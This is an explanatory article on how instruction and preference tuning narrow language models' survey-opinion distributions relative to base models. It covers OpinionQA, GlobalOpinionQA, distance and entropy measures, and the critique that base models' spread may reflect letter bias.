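# Narrowed opinion distributions in preference-tuned language models compared with base models

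## Opinion distributions, base models and tuned models

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. A researcher can therefore survey a model by showing it a multiple-choice question from an opinion poll, measuring the probability it gives each answer, and comparing the result with how the public answered. An opinion distribution is the share of answers that each option receives from a group of people or from a model.

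Since 2023, researchers have compared many base models with their tuned versions and repeatedly found that tuning narrows the distribution of opinions. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, often spreads its probability over the options roughly as a population does. After developers train the same model on human judgements of which replies are better, it tends to put nearly all its probability on one or two options. This narrowing matters to people who use models as stand-ins for survey respondents, and to developers, who now use tuned models to judge the replies on which later models train.

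### How developers make the models

Training starts with next-token prediction over a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which only continues text. In an example from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then a jumble of web-page fragments. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training Llama 3.1 further, answers in two sentences and stops.

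There is reason to expect some spread of opinion in a base model, because a model predicts text best when it gives each continuation the probability with which writers produce it. As Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, the training objective therefore pushes the model towards the distribution of speech in its training population. However, people who write on the web are not a random sample of the public.

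In the next stage, instruction tuning, the model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of requests paired with good replies, so the model learns to answer requests. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose 2022 training method others copied, used roughly 10,000 such examples, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements that one whole reply is better than another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare replies to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. They then adjust the language model so that its own replies earn higher predicted rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) updates the language model directly from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a reward model or reinforcement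 learning. DPO also generates no new replies during training, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists mode collapse, in which a model's output shrinks to a few typical forms, among the documented failures of RLHF.

AI feedback replaces the human judge with a model, called the AI labeler. Anthropic's Constitutional AI is the early large-scale example. A model critiques and revises replies according to written principles, and developers use the revised replies for instruction tuning. Then a model sees a prompt, two replies marked (A) and (B), and a principle, and picks the better reply. In early versions, developers checked which of the two letters had the higher probability, which is nearly how researchers poll a model on its opinions. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement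 costs a dollar or more and an AI one less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are "high-noise and low-bias" and AI data are low-noise and high-bias.

A tuned model is a base model after instruction tuning, preference tuning or both. Released models have usually had both, often in several rounds, and many recent ones have also had reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Comparing a base model with its released counterpart therefore measures the combined effect of all these steps, and is not enough by itself to attribute the effect to one of them.

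### From a survey question to a distribution

The usual way of reading an opinion distribution from a model comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, which pairs 1,498 questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups.

A hypothetical survey might include the question "How much confidence do you have in your local newspaper?" The options are A, a great deal; B, a fair amount; C, not much; and D, none at all. The prompt contains the question and options and ends where the answer letter should come. A base model might assign the four letters log probabilities (natural logarithms) of −1.97, −2.00, −2.08 and −2.30. Exponentiating these gives probabilities of about 0.14, 0.135, 0.125 and 0.10, which add up to 0.50. Dividing each by that total gives the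 model's opinion distribution of 28, 27, 25 and 20 percent.

The calculation leaves out the other half of the probability, which fell on tokens that are not answer letters. Santurkar and colleagues found that every model they studied put at least 30 percent of its probability on the answer choices on average, and that tuned models put much more there. A base model's opinion distribution can therefore reflect less than half of the probability it assigns to its next token, even when its percentages look realistic.

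Two details of the procedure also affect the numbers. Santurkar and colleagues leave out the "Refused" option and compare refusals separately. OpenAI's interface returned log probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, and AI21 Labs' for only 10. When an answer letter was missing from the list, the researchers gave it the largest probability it could have had. Any resulting distortion would make a narrow model look slightly broader than it is.

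Researchers can also ask the same question many times and count the replies, or ask the model to state the percentages. In their survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn against treating the three methods as interchangeable. The warning is justified, because a model's stated percentages are often far flatter than its letter probabilities.

### Measuring spread and distance

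Entropy measures how evenly answers are spread across a question's options. If p is the share of answers each option receives, entropy in bits is H = −Σ p log₂ p. It is 0 when every answer falls on one option and reaches its maximum, log₂ N for N options, when the answers divide evenly. Dividing by that maximum gives a normalized entropy between 0 and 1, which can be compared across questions with different numbers of options.

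Variance can miss a collapse that entropy detects. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) reports a case on a psychological questionnaire with five answer categories. Without a description of the respondent, 60 percent of the simulated answers fell on the midpoint (category 3) and the rest on categories 1 and 5. The variance was still comparable to that of the other conditions, because answers at the ends add a lot to it. Mean entropy, however, was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for real respondents and a maximum of 2.32.

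Entropy describes one distribution at a time. To compare a model with a population, researchers need a distance, and three are in common use:

- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares. It equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- Jensen-Shannon divergence is the entropy of the average of the two distributions, minus the average of their entropies. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. With base-2 logarithms both run from 0 to 1.
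- Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability has to move. For options in a natural order, it is the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative shares (the share choosing A, the share choosing A or B, and so on).

Santurkar and colleagues chose the Wasserstein distance because survey options usually have an order. Suppose everyone answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount" is nearly right and one that always answers "not at all" is as wrong as can be, yet total variation is 1 for both. The Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3. OpinionQA's score for a question is

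score = 1 − WD / (N − 1)

where WD is the Wasserstein distance and N the number of options without the refusal. N − 1 is the largest distance possible, so the score lies between 0 and 1. The representativeness score of a model is the average over all questions, with the whole surveyed population as the comparison.

In a hypothetical survey, people's answers to the newspaper question split 30, 35, 20 and 15 percent across the four options. The table compares these answers with those of the base model above, a tuned model with 97 percent on one option, and an imaginary uniform responder that picks every option equally often.

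| | A / B / C / D (%) | Entropy (bits) | Total variation | Jensen-Shannon distance | Wasserstein distance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 / 35 / 20 / 15 | 1.93 | – | – | – | – |
| Base model | 28 / 27 / 25 / 20 | 1.99 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Tuned model | 1 / 97 / 1 / 1 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Uniform responder | 25 / 25 / 25 / 25 | 2.00 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

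The tuned model's cumulative shares are 1, 98 and 99 percent, compared with 30, 65 and 85 percent for the people. The gaps are 0.29, 0.33 and 0.14, which add up to 0.76, and 1 − 0.76/3 is about 0.75.

The uniform responder beats the tuned model on every distance in the table, although it contains no information about newspapers or people's opinions of them. The tuned model picked the most popular answer, but a model that always gave that answer would score only 0.73. The base model beats the uniform responder by 0.04, and this small margin is why critics suspect that base models may only be guessing.

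The lowest possible score on the newspaper question is 0.40, which a respondent gets by putting all probability on "none at all", so the gap between 0.75 and 0.90 is larger than it looks. OpinionQA's random baseline doesn't help in judging this gap, because it picks one option at random for each question and then sticks to it. On the newspaper question, that baseline would average about 0.59, far below the uniform responder.

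The ranking also depends on people being divided. If their answers had split 2, 94, 2 and 2 percent, the tuned model would score 0.99 and the uniform responder 0.69. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well models reproduce human answers, found a similar pattern in real data. Base models were generally more accurate on questions where human answers had high entropy, and instruction-tuned models were generally more accurate where people agreed.

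Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, still use the OpinionQA score, and they found an odd result that comes from the same property. They asked a tuned model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, to state percentages for questions from the World Values Survey. Mongolia ranked second in alignment among 66 countries and regions, though the model's training data contained virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolian answers happen to be spread almost evenly across the options, and so were the model's stated percentages.

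The figure of 0.24 bits for a tuned model is invented but plausible. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports an experiment with 20 OpinionQA questions, five personas for each and 50 repeated calls for every combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations the model gave the same answer all 50 times, and the average entropy was 0.145 nats, about 0.21 bits. Some repetition is expected when the model is given a persona, since a real person asked the same question 50 times would mostly repeat the answer too. The result therefore does not show how narrow the answers are once pooled across personas. Liu and colleagues looked at the answer-letter probabilities of three tuned models and found average entropies between 0.17 and 0.51, against 0.766 for the human answers. Their figures appear to be normalized, so they cannot be compared with the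 values in the table, which are in bits.

### Narrowing, shifts and lost differences between groups

A low score can come from a narrowed distribution or from a shifted centre. With the newspaper options numbered 1 to 4, the people's average answer is 2.20, the base model's 2.37 and the tuned model's 2.02. The tuned model's average is about as close to the people's as the base model's is, and nearly all of its loss comes from narrowing. A hypothetical model that answered 15, 20, 35 and 30 percent, the people's distribution in reverse, would have the same entropy as the people, 1.93 bits, but an average answer of 2.80. Its score would be 0.80, close to the tuned model's 0.75, although its loss would come entirely from the shifted centre.

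A real model can both shift towards a group's opinions and narrow its distribution. Santurkar and colleagues found a shift towards liberal and well-off respondents, as well as a narrowing in some tuned models. To separate the two effects, they sharpened each human group's distribution until almost all of it lay on the most frequent answer, then checked whether the model was closer to the original or the sharpened distribution. The invented tuned model would score 0.99 against the newspaper readers' sharpened distribution, 0/100/0/0.

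A model can match the overall distribution of opinion while erasing the differences between groups. Take two groups of equal size, of which 80 percent and 20 percent favour some proposal. A model that answers 50 percent for both matches the combined population perfectly, but its entropy for each group is 1 bit, compared with 0.72 bits in the real groups. Wu and Bodhwani construct a worse case, in which the model swaps the groups, giving 20 percent for the first and 80 percent for the second. The combined distribution still matches perfectly, but the total variation distance between the model's answers and the real ones is 0.6 for each group. A model can also exaggerate the differences between groups. Researchers can detect these errors only by comparing the model with each group separately.

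### Three kinds of pluralism

Whether narrowing is a fault depends on what a model is for. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning that it can fairly represent people who disagree.

Distributional pluralism is the property of giving each answer as often as a stated population does. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate it with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. If 50 percent of residents want broad expansion, 30 percent want expansion with exemptions and 20 percent want to keep things as they are, a distributionally pluralistic model gives the three answers in those proportions. A model with a narrowed opinion distribution lacks this property, except where the population itself agrees. Simulated surveys and other stand-ins for a population need distributional pluralism.

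Overton pluralism means presenting all reasonable views in the reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. In the car-free streets example, the model would give all three positions to anyone who asked. The shares do not matter, so a model that puts 97 percent of its probability on one answer letter could still have this property when it writes at length. Deciding which views count as reasonable is difficult, and including too many produces false balance.

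Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully takes on a perspective when asked to. A model told to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, for example, should argue consistently from that priority. Narrow answers need not be a defect here, as long as they reflect the requested perspective. But a model asked to answer as a whole group should still reproduce the disagreement within that group. Sorensen and colleagues note that steering a model toward too broad an attribute risks stereotyping.

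They also see limits to distributional pluralism. A model that matches a population will produce harmful opinions as often as the population does, and random variation is undesirable when developers need tight control of a model's behaviour. Most importantly, someone has to choose which population the model should match, and the right choice is not obvious for a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT.

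## Survey comparisons of released models

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls that Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021, on subjects such as guns, automation, privacy, family life and trust in science. Between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered each poll. Pew sends invitations to a random sample of home addresses and weights the answers to correct for uneven participation. OpinionQA keeps those weights.

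The 60 demographic groups come from twelve traits, including age, region, religion, marital status, income and political ideology. The researchers gave models each question separately, so they rewrote questions that referred to earlier ones and dropped those whose wording depended on an earlier answer.

### Nine models against the US public

The nine models, now outdated, came from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, whose first members date from 2020, and from a smaller developer, AI21 Labs. Four were base models: OpenAI's ada (350 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model) and davinci (175 billion), and AI21's j1-grande (17 billion) and j1-jumbo (178 billion).

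Santurkar and colleagues describe the other five as human-feedback models, but they were trained in different ways. OpenAI made text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 by instruction tuning on human-written replies. As far as Santurkar and colleagues could establish, only text-davinci-003 went through reinforcement learning. AI21's j1-grande-v2-beta is an instruction-tuned version of j1-grande.

The table gives two representativeness scores for each model. The first compares the model with US citizens, with the answer options in Pew's order. The second compares it with all respondents, with the options shuffled. In the shuffled runs, the scores for citizens and for all respondents never differ by more than 0.002, so citizens are a good proxy for the whole public.

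| Model | Kind | Score, Pew's order | Score, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada (OpenAI) | Base | 0.823 | 0.814 |
| j1-jumbo (AI21) | Base | 0.814 | 0.805 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | Base | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta (AI21) | Tuned | 0.802 | 0.801 |
| davinci (OpenAI) | Base | 0.790 | 0.804 |
| text-davinci-002 (OpenAI) | Tuned | 0.762 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-001 (OpenAI) | Tuned | 0.714 | 0.666 |
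| text-ada-001 (OpenAI) | Tuned | 0.707 | 0.656 |
| text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | Tuned | 0.700 | 0.682 |

All four of OpenAI's tuned models score below all four base models, whether the answer options are in Pew's order or shuffled. The gap between davinci and text-davinci-003 is 0.09 in Pew's order and 0.12 after shuffling.

The base model ada scores highest, although it is the smallest by a factor of nearly 50. The smallest model is unlikely to have learned the most about American opinion, so its lead is a reason to suspect that the score partly rewards evenly spread answers, whether or not they reflect knowledge of that opinion.

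The option "Refused", which the representativeness score ignores, gives another reason for suspicion. About 1.5 percent of people's answers were refusals. The base models gave this option between 13 and 21 percent of the probability that fell on the answer letters, while the three tuned davinci models gave it between 1.8 and 3.8 percent. A respondent who picked evenly among five letters, one of them "Refused", would refuse 20 percent of the time. So the tuned davinci models were much closer to people on this option.

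The researchers also scored each of the 60 groups against the whole public in the same way. Even the least typical group was closer to the public than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change, or agnostics from Orthodox Christians on abortion.

The groups have an advantage in this comparison because their members are part of the public, so a large group such as women is partly being compared with itself. This gives small groups almost no help, however. They resemble the public because any large set of Americans spreads its answers over the options, while a model that puts all its probability on one option scores lower on every question that divides people.

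### The shift between groups

The base models' opinions were closest to those of people with low incomes, moderates, and Protestants or Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that this is because the base models were all trained on snapshots of the internet, which have similar pools of writers. OpenAI's tuned models were instead closest to people who were liberal, well-off, highly educated, and either not religious or members of a religion other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism.

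Described this way, the shift sounds like a move towards liberals. The scores for individual groups show something else, as in this comparison of davinci and text-davinci-003:

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.109 |
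| Income $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.069 |
| Less than high school | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.117 |
| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.059 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.700 | 0.095 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.698 | 0.072 |

The tuned model matches every group less closely than davinci does, including liberals. Its score fell about half as much for liberals as for the very conservative, which left liberals as its closest match. Narrowing lowers the score for every group, and the shift of the centre determines which groups' scores fall more.

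The shift also varies by subject. In topic-by-topic scores, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came closest to conservatives on religion.

Every model, base or tuned, poorly represented the opinions of people aged 65 or over, widowed people, Mormons and people who often attend religious services.

### The match with OpenAI's raters

OpenAI had published the demographics of the people who supplied feedback for InstructGPT. Santurkar and colleagues describe these workers as mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, with almost none aged 65 or over. The researchers note that the groups closest to OpenAI's tuned models fit this description. However, they cannot conclude that their method recovers the raters' demographics, because OpenAI has not disclosed its production data or its raters for the released models.

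The scores by group only partly support the match. Education fits well, since the score fell half as much from davinci to text-davinci-003 for postgraduates as for people who had not finished high school. Age does not fit. Davinci scores 0.025 lower for people over 65 than for people under 30, while text-davinci-003 scores only 0.002 lower. If young raters had pulled the model towards their own opinions, the difference should have grown. The base models, which were not trained on ratings, already matched older people's opinions poorly. For the four largest racial and ethnic groups, the scores all fell by between 0.085 and 0.095.

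AI21's tuned model is mostly an exception to this pattern. It scored 0.802 and its predecessor, j1-grande, scored 0.812, a drop of 0.01 compared with 0.09 between OpenAI's models. Like the base models, it was closer to people with incomes under $30,000 (0.813) than to those with incomes of $100,000 or more (0.790).

One possible explanation is that the kind of tuning matters more than whether a model was tuned at all, since AI21 described its model as instruction-tuned to handle requests without examples. But text-davinci-001 also had only instruction tuning, and it scored 0.714. Another possibility, which the researchers raise in a footnote, is that j1-grande had itself received some instruction tuning, in which case AI21's pair would not compare a model before and after tuning. The public information about these models is too limited to decide between the two explanations.

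### Narrow answers and the modal opinion

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single answer option. It expressed approval of Joe Biden's performance more than 99 percent of the time, a higher rate than in any group of Americans.

Prompting a model to adopt a persona could lead it to give substantial probability to a second answer. In a worked example from the published version of their paper, Santurkar and colleagues asked the model to answer as a Democrat how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. The log probabilities were −0.6 for "a great deal" (about 55 percent), −0.8 for "a fair amount" (about 45 percent), and −13.4 for "not too much" and −14.8 for "not at all" (each two in a million or less).

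To find out whether such a model was repeating some group's most common answer, the researchers compared it with the sharpened group distributions described earlier. They made these with temperature scaling, a standard method for making a distribution more or less peaked. If p is the share of the group that chose an option, its sharpened share is

p′ = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all the options and T is the temperature. At T = 1 nothing changes. Santurkar and colleagues used T = 0.001, which raises every share to the thousandth power. In the hypothetical newspaper survey, where 35 percent of people chose "a fair amount" and 30 percent "a great deal", the second option's share after sharpening is about 10⁻⁶⁷. Only near-ties survive. With 35 percent against 34.9, the runner-up would keep about 5 percent.

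The researchers then scored each model against both versions on contentious topics. For a model that always gives one answer, the result depends on which answer it is:

- A model that always chose "a fair amount", the most common answer, would go from 0.73 against the real distribution to 1.00 against the sharpened one.
- One that always chose "a great deal" would only go from 0.60 to 0.67.
- One that always chose "none at all" would fall from 0.40 to 0.33.

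A large gain therefore requires a narrow model that usually picks the group's most common answer. Only one of the nine models, text-davinci-003, showed this pattern clearly, and the groups it matched were liberals and moderates.

Compared with the whole range of Democrats' answers, text-davinci-003 represents Democrats worse than davinci does, scoring 0.718 against 0.781. A researcher who compared only the most frequent answers would instead conclude that text-davinci-003 represents them very well. Several earlier studies that found left-leaning opinions in tuned models had compared them with the dominant views of political groups, so they could not have noticed that the models had lost the disagreement within those groups.

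Most models improved somewhat when asked to answer as a member of a group, but text-davinci-003 still scored below the base model, davinci. It reached 0.767 when answering as a Democrat and 0.748 as a Republican, while davinci reached 0.840 and 0.832. The researchers tried three ways of asking on 500 questions that often divide people, for 22 groups, and kept whichever worked best for each question. That choice favors the models, because it requires already knowing the human answers.

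### GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA covers one country. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to many countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the seventh round of the World Values Survey, a long-running international study of people's beliefs.

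The method resembles OpinionQA's but uses a different distance. For each question, the researchers recorded the model's probability for every option and the share of each country's respondents who chose it. The similarity for the question is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, and a country's score is the average over the questions. Unlike OpinionQA's Wasserstein distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options.

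Durmus and colleagues tested a single model, which Anthropic had tuned with RLHF and Constitutional AI. Its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt asked how someone from China or Russia would respond, its answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make its answers most similar to those of people in countries where those languages are mainly spoken. Its answers to the Russian questions were still closer to American opinion than to Russian opinion.

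On some questions, the model's probability was far more concentrated than opinion in any of the comparison countries. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model assigned "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35 percent. In the surveys, 41 percent of Americans, 49 percent of Turks and 83 percent of Russians chose that answer. Regardless of the other options, the total variation distance between the model's distribution and the survey distribution is at least 0.40 for the United States and 0.82 for Russia.

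Prompting a model to answer as someone from a particular country could change which answer it favoured while leaving its distribution concentrated. One question asked whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable. By default, the model assigned 0.8 percent probability to "morally unacceptable", which about 31 percent of both Americans and Russians chose. When prompted to answer as a Russian, it assigned 73.9 percent to that option and 0.5 percent to "morally acceptable", which 42.1 percent of Russians chose. The distribution was about as narrow as before, but now centred on a stereotype of Russian opinion.

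The people who rated replies for this model were mainly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. They were a broader group than InstructGPT's raters, but the model still gave concentrated answers. Evidence from one model is not conclusive, but it suggests that narrowing can occur without a demographically skewed group of raters.

The study has no base model for comparison, so it cannot show that tuning caused the concentration. Durmus and colleagues cite earlier research for the claim that RLHF-trained models spread probability less evenly over answer options than base models do. They also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries' opinions the answers resembled. The paper does not report how the amount of RLHF affected the spread of the model's opinions.

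### Before and after tuning

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues gave the same questions to base models and their tuned versions, and measured how far each model's answers were from human answers. The pairs came from Meta's LLaMA and Llama 2, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-3 family. LLaMA was paired with two tuned versions, Tulu and Alpaca. Alpaca was trained on examples written by another language model.

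To measure opinions, the researchers used the 741 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in both the United States and Japan had answered. They also used the Machine Personality Inventory, a set of 120 statements such as "Make friends easily" that respondents rate from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", and 600,000 human responses to it from 240 countries.

Base models don't reliably reply with an answer letter, so each prompt opened with three example questions, already answered. To keep those answers from steering the model, the researchers chose them at random, ran every question with five different sets and averaged the five distributions. The averaged distribution is at least as spread out as a typical single run, so the entropies below, if anything, overstate the spread of each model's answers to a single prompt.

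The table gives results for US answers. A smaller Jensen-Shannon distance means a closer match. The entropies are averages over the opinion questions and are probably in nats, so they are not comparable with values in bits.

| Base → tuned | Tuning | Distance, base | Distance, tuned | Distance, base with shuffled labels | Entropy, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Alpaca | Instruction | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 1.38 → 1.15 |
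| LLaMA → Tulu | Instruction | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.38 → 0.67 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | RLHF | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 1.20 → 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | RLHF | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.19 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 7B → IT | Instruction and RLHF | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 1.40 → 0.81 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | Unknown | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.24 → 0.76 |

In every pair, the tuned model was further from American opinion than its base model. The same holds for Japanese and German answers. The loss ranges from 0.02 for the GPT-3 pair to 0.16 for Gemma and Llama 2 13B.

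Entropy also fell with tuning in every pair. Sorensen and colleagues report that base models had 100 percent more entropy on average, though averaging the values in the table gives about 70 percent. The average entropy of the US answers was 0.99. The base models ranged from 1.19 to 1.40, so their answers were all more spread out than people's. The tuned models except Alpaca ranged from 0.51 to 0.81, so theirs were less spread out. Alpaca's entropy was the closest to the human value of any model in the table, yet its answers were slightly further from people's than LLaMA's were, which shows that a similar amount of spread is not enough to match people's answers.

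To test whether spread alone could explain the base models' advantage, the researchers randomly reassigned each model's percentages among the answer options for each question. This kept the entropy the same but removed any information about which option people prefer. Distances from the human responses grew for every model, so both base and tuned models had placed their probability better than chance.

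In four of the six pairs, all but Alpaca and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the base model was closer to Americans than the tuned model was even after its labels were scrambled. Part of the base models' lead in those four pairs therefore comes from having a broad distribution of any kind. For Gemma, the distance from Americans was 0.36 for the base model, 0.45 for the scrambled base model and 0.52 for the tuned model. Spread thus accounts for 0.07 of the base model's 0.16 lead, and information about which options people prefer accounts for the other 0.09. Spread accounts for no more than about half of the lead in any of the six pairs.

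Most models showed the same pattern on the personality statements. Gemma's distance rose from 0.29 to 0.56 with tuning, and LLaMA's rose from 0.22 to 0.32 for Alpaca and 0.48 for Tulu. In the GPT-3 pair, the distance fell from 0.60 for davinci-002 to 0.44 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo also had higher entropy than davinci-002, 0.90 against 0.82, although Sorensen and colleagues write that every base model had higher entropy than its tuned version. They advise caution about this pair because they could not confirm that davinci-002 is a base model or find out what OpenAI had done to GPT-3.5 Turbo.

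### Limits of comparing released models

The uncertainty about GPT-3.5 Turbo applies to most of OpenAI's models. Text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002, which descends from code-davinci-002, a model OpinionQA did not include. Davinci and text-davinci-003 therefore differ in both their starting points and their tuning, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each difference contributed to the fall from davinci's 0.790 to text-davinci-003's 0.700.

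Open models such as Llama 2 and Gemma avoid this problem, because Meta and Google published both the base and the tuned version. But each pair differs by several training steps, so finding out which step narrows the answers requires versions of one model from before and after each step. Tulu, a version of LLaMA with instruction tuning alone, ended 0.14 further from American answers than LLaMA, and Llama 2 7B Chat, with RLHF, ended 0.13 further than its base model. The gap did not grow between LLaMA and Llama 2 if Tulu is the tuned LLaMA model, but it more than doubled if Alpaca is. Sorensen and colleagues remark on the doubling and connect it with Llama 2's additional training data and longer context.

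All three studies also use multiple-choice questions and infer a model's opinion from the probabilities of the answer letters, but chatbot users rarely ask for a letter. In Durmus and colleagues, the model's full reply to the question about unmarried sex began with "Depends on the situation" and then said that, as an AI system, it makes no moral judgements and that the answer varies with personal values and culture. The method counts the letter as a strong preference for one option, even though the rest of the reply declines to express a preference. In their policy brief on OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues warn that answers to multiple-choice prompts may not correspond to a model's behaviour in open-ended conversation.

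Even within the format, the size of the gap depends on the prompt. On the 500 contentious questions, Santurkar and colleagues tried adding an instruction and an example of the answer format before each question. Davinci's score for people aged 18 to 29 rose from 0.796 to 0.844, while text-davinci-003's fell from 0.700 to 0.693, so the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.15. Shuffling the options, as in the first table, lowered text-davinci-002's score by 0.05 and raised davinci's by 0.01. OpenAI's base models still scored higher than its tuned ones after all these changes, but any single figure for the gap is at most an estimate for one way of asking.

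By 2024 OpenAI no longer offered the original davinci or its instruct series, so researchers cannot repeat the OpinionQA experiment on the same models. Later studies, such as *SimBench* and the 2026 measurements by Liu and colleagues, cover newer models. Liu and colleagues found low entropies in three tuned models, which shows that narrow answers persisted after the models that first drew attention to them were withdrawn.

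## Whether a base model's spread is opinion or guessing

A base model may spread its answers over the options because it has learned that people disagree, or because the content of the question has little effect on which letter it predicts. The representativeness score cannot separate these explanations, since a model that picks options uniformly at random scores well wherever people are divided. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) argued in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* that base models' survey answers are close to uniformly random once researchers correct for the models' preference for certain letters.

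### The bias towards the letter A

In one study, researchers gave 43 models 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey, a yearly US Census Bureau survey. The models had between 110 million and 175 billion parameters and included base models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2, tuned versions of some of them, and GPT-4. As in OpinionQA, the researchers derived each model's opinion distribution from the probabilities of the answer letters, and compared it with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

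The researchers first listed the options in the Census Bureau's order. The entropy of a base model's answers depended far more on the model than on the question. For example, people divide almost evenly on the question about sex, and most answer "No" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months, but each model's answers to the two questions had similar entropy. Entropy also tended to rise with model size on every question, regardless of how much people's answers varied.

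Much of this came from a preference for the letter A. The researchers measured it by shuffling the answers among the letters and taking

A-bias = P(A) − 1/k

where P(A) is the average probability of the letter A over all the orderings and k is the number of options. A model without the bias would score 0, because every answer appears next to the A equally often. All the models had a substantial A-bias, and it was about as strong in tuned models as in base models. Models with a few billion parameters or fewer came close to giving one letter every time.

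One likely reason small models prefer option A is that "A" often begins an English sentence. When the researchers relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, small models chose I instead. Using labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, somewhat weakened the preference for particular letters but strengthened the preference for particular positions in the list.

To remove both preferences, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked each question under every possible ordering of the options and averaged the results for each answer. For the longest questions and for OpenAI's models, they used a sample of orderings. Base models of every size then had a normalized entropy of about 1 on every question.

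Suppose the base model's 28, 27, 25 and 20 percent on the newspaper question belonged to the letters A to D, whatever answers stood beside them. "A great deal" would get 28 percent when listed first, 27 percent when listed second, and so on, and it and every other answer would average 25 percent. A model that always chose A would also average 25 percent for each answer, although its entropy for any single prompt would be 0. If the model leaned towards "a fair amount" wherever it appeared, that answer would average more than 25 percent. The flat averages therefore suggest that the base models' letter probabilities contained almost no information about how Americans answer the census.

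However, the census questions ask for facts about a person, such as age, income or health insurance, and the prompt does not describe the person. A base model could fail to connect these questions with the whole US population and still have learned how Americans disagree about gun laws.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on the Pew questions in OpinionQA and on the questions in GlobalOpinionQA, using the original scores. Every model they tested was closer to a uniform responder than to any demographic group or country, so the objection applies to opinion questions too. However, they left out OpenAI's models, which first drew attention to narrowing, because of the cost.

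They also had each model fill in the whole census questionnaire, with its earlier answers in the prompt. For every model, a classifier could tell the simulated questionnaires from real ones with more than 90 percent accuracy. They note that this is compatible with an earlier finding by Argyle and colleagues that GPT-3 predicted a person's answer fairly well when the prompt contained that person's real answers to the other questions. Those real answers supplied much of the information that a simulated population lacks.

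### Why evenly divided groups look best represented

If a model's answers are nearly uniform, its score for a group depends almost entirely on that group's answers. Suppose a second group of newspaper readers answers 10, 60, 20 and 10 percent. A uniform responder scores 0.90 against the original readers, who split 30, 35, 20 and 15 percent, but only 0.83 against the second group. It appears to represent the original readers better, although it has no information about either group.

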